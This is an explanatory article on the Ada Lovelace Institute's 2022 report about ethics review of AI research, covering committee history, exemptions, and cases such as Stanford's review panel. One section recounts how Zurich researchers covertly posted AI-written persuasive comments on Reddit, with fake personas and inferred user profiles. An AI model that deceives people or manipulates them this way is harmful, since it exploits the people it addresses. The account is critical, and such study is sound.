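# "Looking before we leap": the 2022 report on ethics review of AI and data science research

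## The report and the committees it studied

*Looking before we leap* is a report on how research ethics committees in universities and companies handle research in artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. These committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, review research proposals and can require changes or refuse approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute concerned with data and AI, published the report on 13 December 2022 in partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and the University of Exeter. The report's five authors are Mylene Petermann and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Niccolò Tempini of Exeter, Kirstie Whitaker of the Turing Institute, and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, who runs a consultancy on AI ethics and research governance.

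The main conclusion of "Looking before we leap" is that most committees are poorly equipped to review AI research. The committees grew out of medicine, where the person at risk is usually the patient or volunteer in the study. Harm from AI research often falls on people who never took part, and it may appear only after the research is finished and someone has built a product on it. The first commercial text-to-image products, for example, appeared less than a year after the initial research. There is also far more AI research to review. The number of AI papers on the open repository arXiv rose from 5,487 in 2015 to 34,376 in 2020.

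The authors want to keep the committees and give them a larger job, with the money and people to do it. News coverage made their verdict sound harsher. Times Higher Education's *Ethics committees ‘struggling to deal with’ AI research* (2022) opened by calling university panels "unfit" for the task, but later quoted Strait as saying that committees could play an important role "with the right resources, expertise, incentives and frameworks in place". Kherroubi Garcia (2023), in a summary with the same title as the report, wrote that there was no need to "reinvent the wheel".

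### How a committee works

A researcher applies for ethics review before the study begins, typically while planning it or seeking a grant. The application describes the method and the risks the researcher foresees. Many committees then sort applications using a checklist of questions, such as whether the study will involve children or another vulnerable group, or whether the researchers will deceive anyone, for instance by opening a fake account to observe a right-wing community online. If any answer is yes, the application goes to the full committee. Otherwise, it may go through expedited review, in which one or two members can approve it and may look at only part of it, such as the handling of data.

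In either case, the reviewers compare the researcher's account of the risks with their own view of what could go wrong. They may recommend or require changes, and then they make a single decision before the research starts.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's statement that committees have no further checks to make after approval is too strong as a general description. The University of Oxford's *Research Ethics Policy* (2026) requires researchers to submit every later change to the study, and to wait for a new favourable opinion before making a substantial one. Oxford's committees may also ask for annual reports, and they can suspend or withdraw approval. But these checks mostly depend on researchers reporting changes to the study, breaches of its protocol or dangers to participants. Researchers have little reason to go back to the committee if a study runs to plan and someone else then misuses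 the results.

### Where the model came from

The history of research ethics explains what committees focus on. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners included ten principles for permissible experiments in their verdict. These principles, which became known as the Nuremberg Code, require the voluntary consent of a competent person who understands what the experiment involves. They make the researcher responsible for weighing the risks and for stopping an experiment that is likely to injure or kill, and they put the participant's rights above any benefit to society.

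The World Medical Association, which represents physicians, adopted its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. The Declaration introduced the idea of weighing risk against benefit, and its 1975 revision assigned both judgments to independent committees. The Declaration did not define acceptable risk, so each institution has had to decide for itself.

In the United States, a scandal led to mandatory ethics review. For 40 years the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute followed about 600 Black men, 399 of them with syphilis, to see how the disease develops untreated. The researchers deceived the men about the study and withheld the cure after it became available in the 1940s. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required IRB approval for human-subjects research funded by the federal health department. The term covers research that the rules treat as involving living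 people, directly or through identifiable information about them. The commission that Congress set up then wrote the Belmont Report (1979), which has three principles: respect for persons, which includes informed consent; beneficence, or a favourable balance of benefit over harm; and justice, a fair spread of burdens and benefits. In 1991 the Common Rule, the federal regulation that still governs such review, extended the requirement to federally funded human-subjects research in general, with exemptions that are important for AI.

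British committees began informally in the National Health Service (NHS) around 1966 and were formalised in 1991. Most university committees date from after 2000. The Health Research Authority coordinates the NHS committees and tells them how to operate, but university committees outside health have no equivalent body, and their procedures differ even within one institution. Exeter, for example, has a central committee and 11 devolved ones. The Common Rule requires at least five members, including one from outside the institution. The Health Research Authority recommends 18, and Britain's Economic and Social Research Council recommends at least seven. Members are generally unpaid.

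The codes all assume that the researcher and the subject deal with each other directly, and "Looking before we leap" treats this assumption as the root of the problem. A doctor running a trial knows who the patients are and can explain the risks to them. Someone who trains a model on photographs from the web usually cannot. The people in those photographs are data subjects, meaning that researchers use their data, often without any contact with them. Oxford's 2026 policy nonetheless still draws its core principles from the Belmont Report and the 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki.

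### Three kinds of ethical risk

"Research ethics" is a loose term, and the Ada Lovelace Institute divides what it covers into three kinds of risk. An imaginary project that trains software to read emotions from photographs of faces can serve as an example.

Research process harm comes from how researchers carry out a study. Here it might be a breach of privacy, because the people in the photographs never agreed to this use or because a stranger could identify them from the published data.

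Research integrity concerns whether the work is honest, transparent and robust. For example, it covers whether the researchers reported the software's accuracy truthfully and whether another team could reproduce their results.

Societal impact covers the effects on people outside the study, including those from later use or misuse of the results. For example, an employer might buy a study's face-analysis software to screen job applicants and reject people whose faces it misreads.

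Committees cover harm from the research process. They leave integrity largely to peer reviewers, who see the finished work, and to whistleblowers and other scientists who try to repeat it. Societal impact mostly has no regular reviewer. The idea that researchers should anticipate it is called responsible research and innovation, and it developed separately from the committees, partly out of a 1990s programme on the social implications of genomics. The report's central proposal is that committees should review societal impact too.

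Committees are supposed to promote research of value to society, and they may weigh a study's benefits to society against the risks to its participants when deciding whether to approve it. Oddly, possible harm to society does not count in the same way as a reason to hold a project back. Committees have few frameworks even for assessing the benefits.

### The evidence behind the verdict

The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a British public funder, paid for the project with a £100,000 grant. The authors reviewed the literature, held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts.

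"Looking before we leap" bases most of its account of university committees on published research, which makes up most of its 250 footnotes. Participants' remarks appear throughout the report, but the interviews are the smallest part of its evidence. The workshops matter more for the choice of the six challenges and for the discussion of companies, on which little has been published.

Much of that literature is about committees in general. For instance, "Looking before we leap" cites a 2011 review by Silberman and Kahn, which found that American boards treated similar projects very differently. Some approved them without conditions, some imposed heavy restrictions and some refused them. This inconsistency is a real and long-standing failing, but it shows nothing particular about AI. The report also claims that data-intensive research makes such problems worse, relying on a 2018 article by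 Dove and Garattini that reports the views of experts.

"Looking before we leap" states two limits of its research. It covers only the UK, Europe and the United States. Most of the published material on company review comes from the companies, so the researchers could not readily verify it, or much of what company staff told them.

A third limit is that "Looking before we leap" is not based on a representative sample of committees or decisions, and it gives no numbers for phrases such as "many RECs" and "several participants". It names controversial projects that passed review, which proves that review can fail, but these cases can't show how often it fails or how often a committee quietly stops a bad project. "Most committees are poorly equipped" is therefore an informed judgement by people who know the field rather than a measurement.

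The circle of those people was also rather small. The report thanks three reviewers, and two of them, Edward Dove and Will Hawkins, also appear in its list of workshop and interview participants. Dove co-wrote the 2018 article too. The third reviewer, Gabrielle Samuel, wrote or co-wrote several of the studies in the footnotes. The report also cites publications by two other participants, Brent Mittelstadt and Lauri Kanerva. Participants who check a draft can catch misquotation, and some overlap is expected among specialists in a narrow field. But when the workshops agree with the literature, the agreement sometimes comes from one person who contributed to both.

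Two of the report's three examples, the Turing Institute and Exeter, are also among the three institutions behind it. The third example is a Welsh databank. The account of Exeter is candid about a lack of specialist knowledge of AI. The Turing Institute is a weaker case, because the main text presents its system of continuous review as already developed, while an appendix describes changes still in progress.

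The funding is less of a concern. A background paper by the Ada Lovelace Institute (2022) lists this project as one of three at the institute that the AHRC supported, and Exeter's repository entry for Petermann, Tempini and colleagues (2022) names the Turing Institute as a second sponsor. The AHRC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body, and according to UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, the council has taken the recommendations into its own programme on responsible AI. But several of those recommendations call for funders to spend more and demand more, so it is unlikely that they were written to please a funder.

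Later work supports the complaint about expertise and training. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* covers 38 articles, 14 of which have findings on ethical, legal or regulatory expertise. Many of these 14 describe committees short of ethics expertise, in some cases according to the members themselves. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, staff and members of health research committees in Tanzania, which the 2022 report did not cover, said their training dealt mainly with clinical trials and hardly touched AI. These studies, too, mostly describe what people lack, and they don't establish how much worse the resulting decisions are.

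In 2023 Oxford's central ethics committee began to reconsider how the university governs AI research, and it read *Looking before we leap* in the process. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop that the committee held for researchers and committee members in March 2024. The participants' verdict was milder than the report's. They generally agreed that the established principles still hold for AI and that existing structures provide "a good basis" for reviewing it. Some worried that committees would be too cautious, classing every AI project as high-risk and holding up harmless ones. The workshop also called for training, a panel of specialist advisers and a trial of repeated review, all of which the 2022 report had proposed in some form. The two groups disagree more about how serious the problems are than about what to do next.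 Oxford's evidence is not of a stronger kind than the report's, since the university was examining its own system and everyone who wrote the article had been at the workshop.

### The six challenges and eight recommendations

The challenges are these:

1. Committees lack the resources, expertise and training to review AI research.
2. Traditional research ethics principles fit AI research badly.
3. Principles specific to AI research are still emerging, and committees apply them unevenly.
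4. Projects that span several sites, or join public bodies with companies, add to inconsistent decisions.
5. Committees struggle to judge harms that arise during or after a project.
6. Corporate committees, the internal review bodies of companies, disclose little about their work.

The recommendations, with those who should act on them:

1. Committees: require impact statements, in which researchers describe their project's likely effects on society.
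2. Committees: review high-risk projects at several stages.
3. Committees: recruit members from other disciplines and from groups that the research affects.
4. Research institutions: set up hubs for training and shared knowledge.
5. Companies: publish their review criteria and consult outsiders.
6. National and international bodies: agree common principles for AI research, a "Belmont 2.0".
7. Funders, conferences and journals: reward researchers who think about societal impact.
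8. Policymakers and funders: pay for ethics review.

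## Which projects are reviewed, and how risks to people in the data are judged

Many AI projects don't have to go through ethics review. Review is usually required for human-subjects research, and the Common Rule has exceptions for privately funded work, analysis of publicly available data and further analysis of existing datasets. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, most other research ethics guidelines also exempt projects that use public or existing data. Some committees add an exemption for data that researchers anonymise after collecting them.

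### Ways past the committee

Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford argued in 2016 that institutions usually don't regard data science as an intervention in anyone's body or life, and so don't think it involves human subjects. But researchers can affect people without meeting them. Facebook researchers, for example, built a system that looked for signs of suicidal intent in users' posts. The company could pass the system's findings to the police, who might then visit the person. Inferences from posts come under looser rules than a therapist's records on the same person.

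Public data are exempt from review on the assumption that using them carries minimal risk. But people decide what to publish with human readers in mind. Someone who posts a portrait on a dating site has shown their face to strangers, but hasn't agreed to let software guess at things they left out of their profile. Guidelines also treat surveillance camera footage as public, although the people who walk past the camera haven't decided to publish anything.

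Reusing a dataset makes the original consent harder to trace. Flickr Faces HQ, for example, holds 70,000 images of faces from a photo-sharing site, and researchers may use them under a Creative Commons licence. The licence covers copyright, but the person who uploaded a photograph may not be the person in it. Once such a dataset becomes a benchmark, a standard collection on which teams compare their models, each new project is exempt from review because the data already exist. Some participants in the Institute's workshops thought committees should ask more than whether a dataset had ethical clearance when it was first collected. A datasheet would help by recording how the data were gathered, whom to ask about them and what ethical problems they might raise.

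Removing names often fails to make data anonymous. If a hospital's dataset keeps each patient's postcode, date of birth and sex, anyone with a marketing list that includes names and the same details can match the two. Data can also reveal a diagnosis without any matching. If the dataset shows that every man over 80 from one village has dementia, a neighbour learns each man's diagnosis. Workshop participants said it was hard to tell whether a project's data were really anonymous, and that committees needed expertise to find out. The exemption for anonymous data also leaves the period of greatest risk unreviewed, since researchers who anonymise data after collection hold the identifiable version first.

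There is still a case for exemptions. A team that tests a cheaper way of training an image model on a standard dataset is unlikely to hurt anyone, and unpaid committees could not read every such project in full. Sorting projects by risk would make more sense than sorting them by the source of their data. The UK Statistics Authority already has a self-assessment tool for this. Kerasidou and colleagues report that participants at Oxford's 2024 workshop asked for research into types of AI to produce criteria for high and low risk. The participants thought a new diagnostic tool might need full review, while a project that used AI to help turn research findings into art might need only expedited review.

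Even research with direct participants is often published without any mention of ethics review, so exemptions don't explain every gap. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to search papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, from 2021 to 2023. Roughly 9% of the papers collected original data from people. Of these, 25.8% reported independent ethics review (53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI), and 17.5% reported consent. Some papers may have had review without mentioning it, so the figures measure reporting rather than compliance. In psychology, however, such reporting is standard.

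### Two studies of faces

The best-known examples in the 2022 report are two studies from 2018. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that neural networks were more accurate than people at detecting sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Cunrui Wang and colleagues analysed the facial features of Chinese ethnic groups. The Institute describes this work as the recognition of Uighurs.

The Institute's account of how these studies went ahead is confused. It lists software said to identify homosexuality among research that passed ethics review. Later it writes that committees reviewed both projects and passed them because using images scraped from the internet did not make them human-subjects research. This conflates approval, for which a committee weighs the risks to participants, with a ruling that a project is not human-subjects research, by which the committee decides it need not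 weigh them. It is also possible that researchers never submitted the project for review.

An institutional review board (IRB) appears to have approved the sexual orientation study. The Institute's source is a 2017 essay by Metcalf whose title opens with the quotation "The study has been approved by the IRB". For the ethnicity study, the Institute cites only the paper itself and names no committee, so the example is not evidence of what committees do.

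A wider definition of human subjects would bring in projects that nobody submits for review, but it would not have stopped a study that a committee had already approved. To stop it, the committee would have had to object to what others might do with the software, and under the Common Rule, American boards should not consider such long-range effects.

### The people who label the data

Data labellers tag images or rate a model's answers, often through online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Many work for low pay, and some clients refuse to pay for finished work or demand too much work in too little time. Ethics committees don't routinely consider labellers' wellbeing, and participants in the 2021 workshops could not say whether labellers count as human subjects.

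Whether data annotators count as human subjects depends largely on a phrase in the Common Rule, which covers "an individual about whom an investigator [...] obtains information". An annotator who marks the pedestrians in a street scene gives information about the picture, while one who rates jokes for offensiveness also reveals something about their own views. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the professional body for research on language technology, distinguishes annotators from human subjects in its checklist for authors. McKee sees a strong argument for counting annotators as participants, because they would then gain protection and oversight.

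The Institute suggests that universities could instead draw on their human resources departments' pay policies and give labellers the protections that other workers have. That would probably deal with wages faster than an ethics committee could, but a committee would be better placed to ask, before the work starts, how many violent images one person will have to look at.

### How committees judge the risks

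When a project does reach a committee, its members apply consent rules that assume direct contact between researcher and subject. Workshop participants discussed asking people for consent again at each stage of a project, but doubted that this was practical with very large datasets. They also questioned the value of consent when people can't foresee how their data will be used later. Pournaras (2023), in *Science in the Era of ChatGPT, Large Language Models and Generative AI*, argues that when a study has participants talk to a commercial chatbot, the researcher does not fully control what the company collects in the background and should tell participants so.

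A main worry in the workshops was that committees give too much weight to consent and too little to wider concerns. In a 2021 study that the Institute cites, Gabrielle Samuel and colleagues found that some committees concentrate on data privacy when they review AI projects, and that people think this requires no technical knowledge of AI. European data protection law has encouraged this focus on privacy since 2018 because it gives committees specific questions to ask about how data is stored and who can access it.

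A fuller review needs someone who understands the method and someone who knows the field where researchers will apply it. Committees within a single department often have neither a mix of disciplines nor lay members. They can call in specialists, but workshop participants doubted there was money for this. Participants also called committee membership a "thankless" task and said the few people with the right knowledge risked being overloaded.

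Published AI principles don't make up for review committees' lack of expertise. Most are written for organisations that develop and use AI systems, and few deal with research. The engineering association IEEE included a chapter on research in its 2019 guidance but did not explain how a committee should turn the principles into review questions. The Association of Internet Researchers offers more practical advice, including on consent for scraped data, but its guidelines are voluntary and cover only online research.

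The judgement therefore depends a good deal on which committee members review the project. Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick found in 2018 that members disagreed widely about research on social media. The title of their article quotes two of the views, that such data are "a fair game" and that using them is "a form of covert research". The Institute attributes part of the disagreement to members' differing experience of such cases, which suggests that training would help.

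For projects that span several countries, most biomedical guidelines recommend review by a committee in every jurisdiction. This helps because a committee in one country might not know another country's rules. Canada, for instance, requires social scientists who study indigenous peoples to involve the community, and a committee in London might not know that. But a team with data from a dozen countries may then have to submit a dozen applications and receive conflicting answers, without knowing exactly whose data it holds.

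Partnerships with companies raise further disputes over who owns the findings and who may use the data. The Institute gives the example of a plan to pool the records of general practice patients in England for researchers and commercial partners. Critics said the NHS had failed to alert patients, and millions opted out. The case shows how much a loss of trust can harm research, but it is not evidence that committees are inconsistent.

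### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A later case can test the diagnosis. In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly experimented on its members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts posted AI-written comments, 1,783 of them according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

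The researchers described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each new post at random to one of three treatments. In the first, language models were given only the post. In the second, a model was first given up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, a model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote in the style of the forum. The models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

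In an experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit, a researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The accounts still posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The news site iAfrica reported that the models' instructions falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

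The comments won deltas 18% of the time with personal profiles, 17% without them and 9% in the forum's own style, compared with 3% for ordinary users. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. The difference between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that profiling people without their knowledge made the comments more persuasive. Although a committee could not have known this beforehand, it could have asked the researchers to try the experiment without profiles first.

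This study was not kept from review by any of the usual exemptions. A university spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had considered it in 2024, as one of four studies in a project on reducing political polarisation (Ho, 2025). The researchers wrote that the committee had approved the study. But the university told the press that the committee had called it exceptionally challenging, and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force.

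The researchers went ahead without telling the users, although the forum bans AI-generated comments. They apologised for breaking the rule but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that they gladly help researchers who ask first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who had not consented. However, a test on old threads can't show whether a live user would change their mind.

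Wider expertise might have improved the committee's judgement of harm. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but maintained that the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", were minimal. It was thinking of injury to individuals, while Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, saw damage to the forum itself, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people. A moderator or a scholar of online communities could have raised this with the committee in 2024.

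But the committee already knew enough to tell the researchers to inform people and follow the platform's rules. It could not require them to do so. The same advice would have been harder to disregard if it had come from one of Oxford's committees, which can suspend or withdraw approval.

Reddit responded with "formal legal demands", as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Talking to the communities should bring in the missing knowledge, but neither change makes the committee's advice binding.

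### Who should sit on a committee

The Institute cites the SAIL Databank in Wales as a model of mixed membership. SAIL gives researchers access to more than 30 billion records about people, mainly from health and other public services. To keep identities separate, an NHS organisation receives the demographic details and assigns each person a code, while the rest of the record goes straight to SAIL.

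A panel reviews requests to use SAIL's data. It includes members of the public and people from public health bodies, the Welsh government and the British Medical Association. They ask whether a project would improve health or public services, and whether its results could expose a person or a small group. They can approve the project, reject it or recommend changes. Approved researchers work inside SAIL's computing environment and can't take data out, and someone at SAIL checks their results before release.

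SAIL's panel has the power that Zurich's committee lacked, because researchers can't get the data without permission. But this power comes from SAIL's control of the records, and no university committee controls Reddit or the photographs on the open web. It is also unclear how much the public members affect decisions. The Institute doesn't evaluate their effect and calls for future study. It adds that public members need fair pay, and that appointing them achieves little if they don't feel able to speak up.

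Exeter has considered a specialist group on AI and data science, but people who know the subject well enough to review a project may be too close to those who proposed it. According to Kerasidou and colleagues, Oxford is setting up a specialist panel to advise its committees, starting a register of AI studies so that staff can track review outcomes and spot recurring problems, and considering training for committee members.

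### Training, common principles and pay

For training, the Institute proposes hubs where researchers and committee members can find past applications and decisions, contact details for outside experts and a list of datasets to avoid. Such a list is needed because researchers have continued to use videos recorded on Duke University's campus after Duke withdrew them over ethical concerns. The Institute and its partners have also written six imaginary applications for practice. Past decisions would help committees treat similar projects alike, though a committee that follows a bad precedent will repeat its mistake. The hubs would need researchers' permission before sharing their real applications.

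The proposed "Belmont 2.0" would be an international set of principles for AI research, with guidance on applying them. An organisation such as the OECD would lead the work and have to include countries that had little say in the older codes. The Institute concedes that principles would not solve the problem of putting them into practice. One of its sources, Brent Mittelstadt, went further in 2019, arguing that medical principles work because doctors have common aims, duties to their patients and a profession that can hold them to account, none of which AI developers have to the same degree. If the participants in Oxford's workshop are right that the established principles still hold, committees need worked examples more than a new declaration.

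Recent law does not fill the gap. Kerasidou and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act of 2024 does not directly cover scientific research, although it will affect researchers who want to test their tools in the real world, and that Britain has relied on existing regulators and voluntary principles. McKee proposes keeping the three Belmont principles, renaming respect for persons "autonomy", and adding accountability because companies have far more money and legal power than the people they study. Pournaras has drawn up ten recommendations for committees that review work with generative AI, and suggests that language models could explain unfamiliar research to members from other fields.

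Nearly all of this takes time that committee members now give for free. The Institute asks the British government to set aside research funding for ethics training and for committees, and asks institutions to pay staff and outside experts for their work. It does not estimate the cost, which would rise with each of its other proposals. Repeated review would add the most, since the Institute says it could take several times the hours that members now give.

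## How effects on society can be reviewed

In the United States, better training and more money would not be enough to bring societal impact into ethics review, because under the Common Rule a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. Similarly, when a board weighs the risks of a study of memory, it should leave out the chance that the findings will help advertisers encourage harmful habits.

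The rule is lopsided, since boards may still count a study's benefits to society in its favour. But without it, board members could block a study because they disliked the policies its findings might support.

The rule also does not exclude every harm to outsiders. In *The protection of non-subjects from research harm*, SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on research participants, recommends that boards look for risks to anyone a study is likely to endanger, whether or not they are legally subjects. If a volunteer wears a recording device at home, for example, the board should consider the rest of the family. An employer's later use of the same technology, by contrast, would be a long-range effect.

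The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions no such rule for British committees, which seem to leave out societal impact because of habit and a lack of means. Their institutions give them no framework for judging it, and they often lack the capacity to find out what happened to projects after approving them. Workshop participants thought committees could ask, for instance, whether a project's aims justify the energy needed to train a large model, though it is unclear how many members could judge the answer.

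Researchers have this habit too. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, the bioethicist David Magnus recalls a project to develop wearable robotic devices. The team had thoroughly addressed the risks to its volunteers but had not considered the privacy problems that could arise once people wore the devices outside the laboratory.

### Impact statements and reasons to write them

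The first recommendation in "Looking before we leap" is that researchers submit an impact statement when they apply for ethics review. In it, they would summarise the good and bad effects they expect, including possible misuse, and say where their findings might not hold, for instance because the findings rest on assumptions about one part of the world. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants researchers to be trained in this first, and suggests making the training a condition of funding or approval.

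Researchers currently have little reason to assess how their work might affect society. They advance by publishing novel results, and they often make broad claims about benefits to society, but nobody rewards them for describing possible harms. Recommendation 7 is meant to change this. Funders could require an impact statement before they award a grant, and conferences and journals could ask for one and reward papers that handle ethical questions well. The Institute concedes that peer reviewers are already busy and unpaid, and that they lack clear standards for judging such statements. Some researchers would also have little to write, because their work's effects on society are hard to trace. One workshop participant gave the examples of theoretical problems and small gains in efficiency.

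### An invented proposal to identify gang members

One of the practice applications by the Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners shows what a committee could do with such a statement. In it, imaginary researchers want to train software to recognise gang tattoos for London's Metropolitan Police and the prison service. The two bodies hold over 1.3 million photographs of tattoos that officers took during arrests, surveillance and interviews with new prisoners. An officer has labelled each person with one of more than 83 gangs, or with "none". Comparing a suspect's tattoos with the collection by hand can take 14 hours. The software would save that time, and the prison service could use the results to keep members of rival gangs apart.

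An ordinary committee would start with consent and privacy. It would ask whether the police told people that the photographs might be used to train software. People under surveillance presumably didn't know that anyone was photographing them. The applicants regard the data as non-personal because the photographs carry no names and the team has left out tattoos on faces. But a code links all the photographs of one person, and a distinctive tattoo may be enough to identify its owner. The committee would also ask which other agencies might get the data, and how reliable the labels are when they rest on one officer's judgement.

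Even if the applicants answered all this well, the software could still do harm when the police used it as intended. If officers have been too quick to label people in one ethnic group as gang members, the software will learn to do the same. Someone wrongly flagged could face a longer sentence or more police attention, and a gang member the software missed could end up in a prison with rivals. The applicants are also considering a follow-up project in which software would predict a person's role in the gang, such as hitman.

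The applicants acknowledge the danger of bias and wrong predictions. They promise that a human will still make the decisions, that the system will be tested in live trials, and that every prediction will carry a warning that the model is not 100% accurate. The trials are meant to compare predictions with people's actual gang membership, but if officers decide who is a member, the trials will test the software against the same kind of judgement it was trained on.

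The application gives no error rates, so the figures here are assumed for illustration. Suppose the police check 2,000 people, of whom 100 are gang members, and the software correctly flags 90% of the members and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 90 members and 95 of the other 1,900 people, so just over half of the 185 people flagged would not be gang members.

The proposed warning would be true but nearly useless. "Not 100% accurate" describes a system that is wrong once in a thousand flags as well as one that is wrong half the time. An officer would need to know the share of flags that are wrong, and this depends on whom the police check. With the same assumed error rates, it changes as follows:

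| Gang members among 2,000 people checked | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 95 | 51% |
| 20 | 18 | 99 | 85% |

When a check takes 14 hours, the police have good reason to save it for strong suspects. If it took seconds, they could check everyone they arrest, and a larger share of the flags would be wrong even though the software was the same. The researchers can't state that share accurately on the label because they don't control how the police will use the system. A committee that reviewed societal impact could ask for a way to challenge a flag and a written agreement that limits the software to, for example, prison placement. It would have to look beyond what the applicants wrote, since they already filled in the form's section on wider harms at some length.

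### Stanford's panel

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) gives each statement at least two critical readers. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain that they attached the review to a grant programme at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) because researchers often need funding, whereas most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without review by the university's institutional review board.

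Applicants send HAI a statement of one or more pages with their proposal. In the first part, they describe the risks to the society they are studying, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles for reducing those risks and show how the project's design applies them. The ESR's founders added the second part after early applicants named risks only to argue that these were unlikely.

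HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends those it would like to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from a different background. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, then decides which to clear and which to send back. The panel's chairs discuss changes with the researchers whose proposals were sent back, until the chairs can recommend funding or, as a last resort, advise against it. HAI makes the final decision and releases the money only when the process is over.

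One team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students learning over the long term. The panel warned that the system might focus on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers promised to consult experts on educational equity and to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present.

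A team developing stress sensors for the workplace gave a weaker answer. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers might misuse the sensors, but at first promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel sent the proposal back, they agreed to explain the design's privacy protections in every paper they published. The panel accepted this commitment, although, like the warning on the tattoo software, it depends on the eventual user paying attention.

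In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%) at least once, and eventually supported every project. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58% felt the process had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those whose proposals had not been sent back said they would do so only if required.

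The survey was small, and *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77% for the share of respondents who felt an influence. In interviews with 16 researchers, four could name something concrete they had changed, and six others said it was too early to tell. One engineering team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy.

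Without a comparison group, these reports can't show what the researchers would have done without the review. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand, and they note that a few people had applied to the programme because of the ESR. Even if the review did change a project's design, that is not evidence that the change prevented harm. A fairer test would have all grant-holders write a statement, give only some of them the panel's comments, and then have outsiders compare the resulting plans.

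The panel's comments are better evidence that a second reader helps, because they don't depend on what researchers said about themselves. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned, although this count doesn't show how serious the missing risks were.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, covering more than $67 million in research funding, according to a submission by Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. Researchers and panellists raised bias as a risk in 80% of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%, but these figures don't measure how often their concerns were justified.

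In one case, researchers were developing software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted them to do more, so they consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then returned to the ESR, which began work on its own framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

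The ESR was still part of Stanford HAI's grant process in 2026. Applicants for that year's Seed Grants had to submit a statement, and the published selection criteria included the ESR's recommendations. A large funder may not be able to copy the arrangement. Magnus said in 2021 that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals was very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or junior researchers could sort the proposals first, sparing the faculty panel about half of them.

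### Conferences and funders

The AI conference NeurIPS asked for impact statements at the end of a project, when researchers submitted their papers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe the rules for 2020. All authors had to discuss possible good and bad consequences, though those with very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. The conference would not reject a paper solely for a poor statement, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns. A group of ethics advisers received 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset.

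Some researchers objected that the statements were a burden and would become a box-ticking exercise, and others feared they would discourage some kinds of research. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with ethical questions in a checklist for authors, and still used it in 2022. A checklist takes less time, but readers probably learn less from it than from a written account. Both also come late in the research, because by the time of submission the tattoo researchers would have trained their software and the police might already have it.

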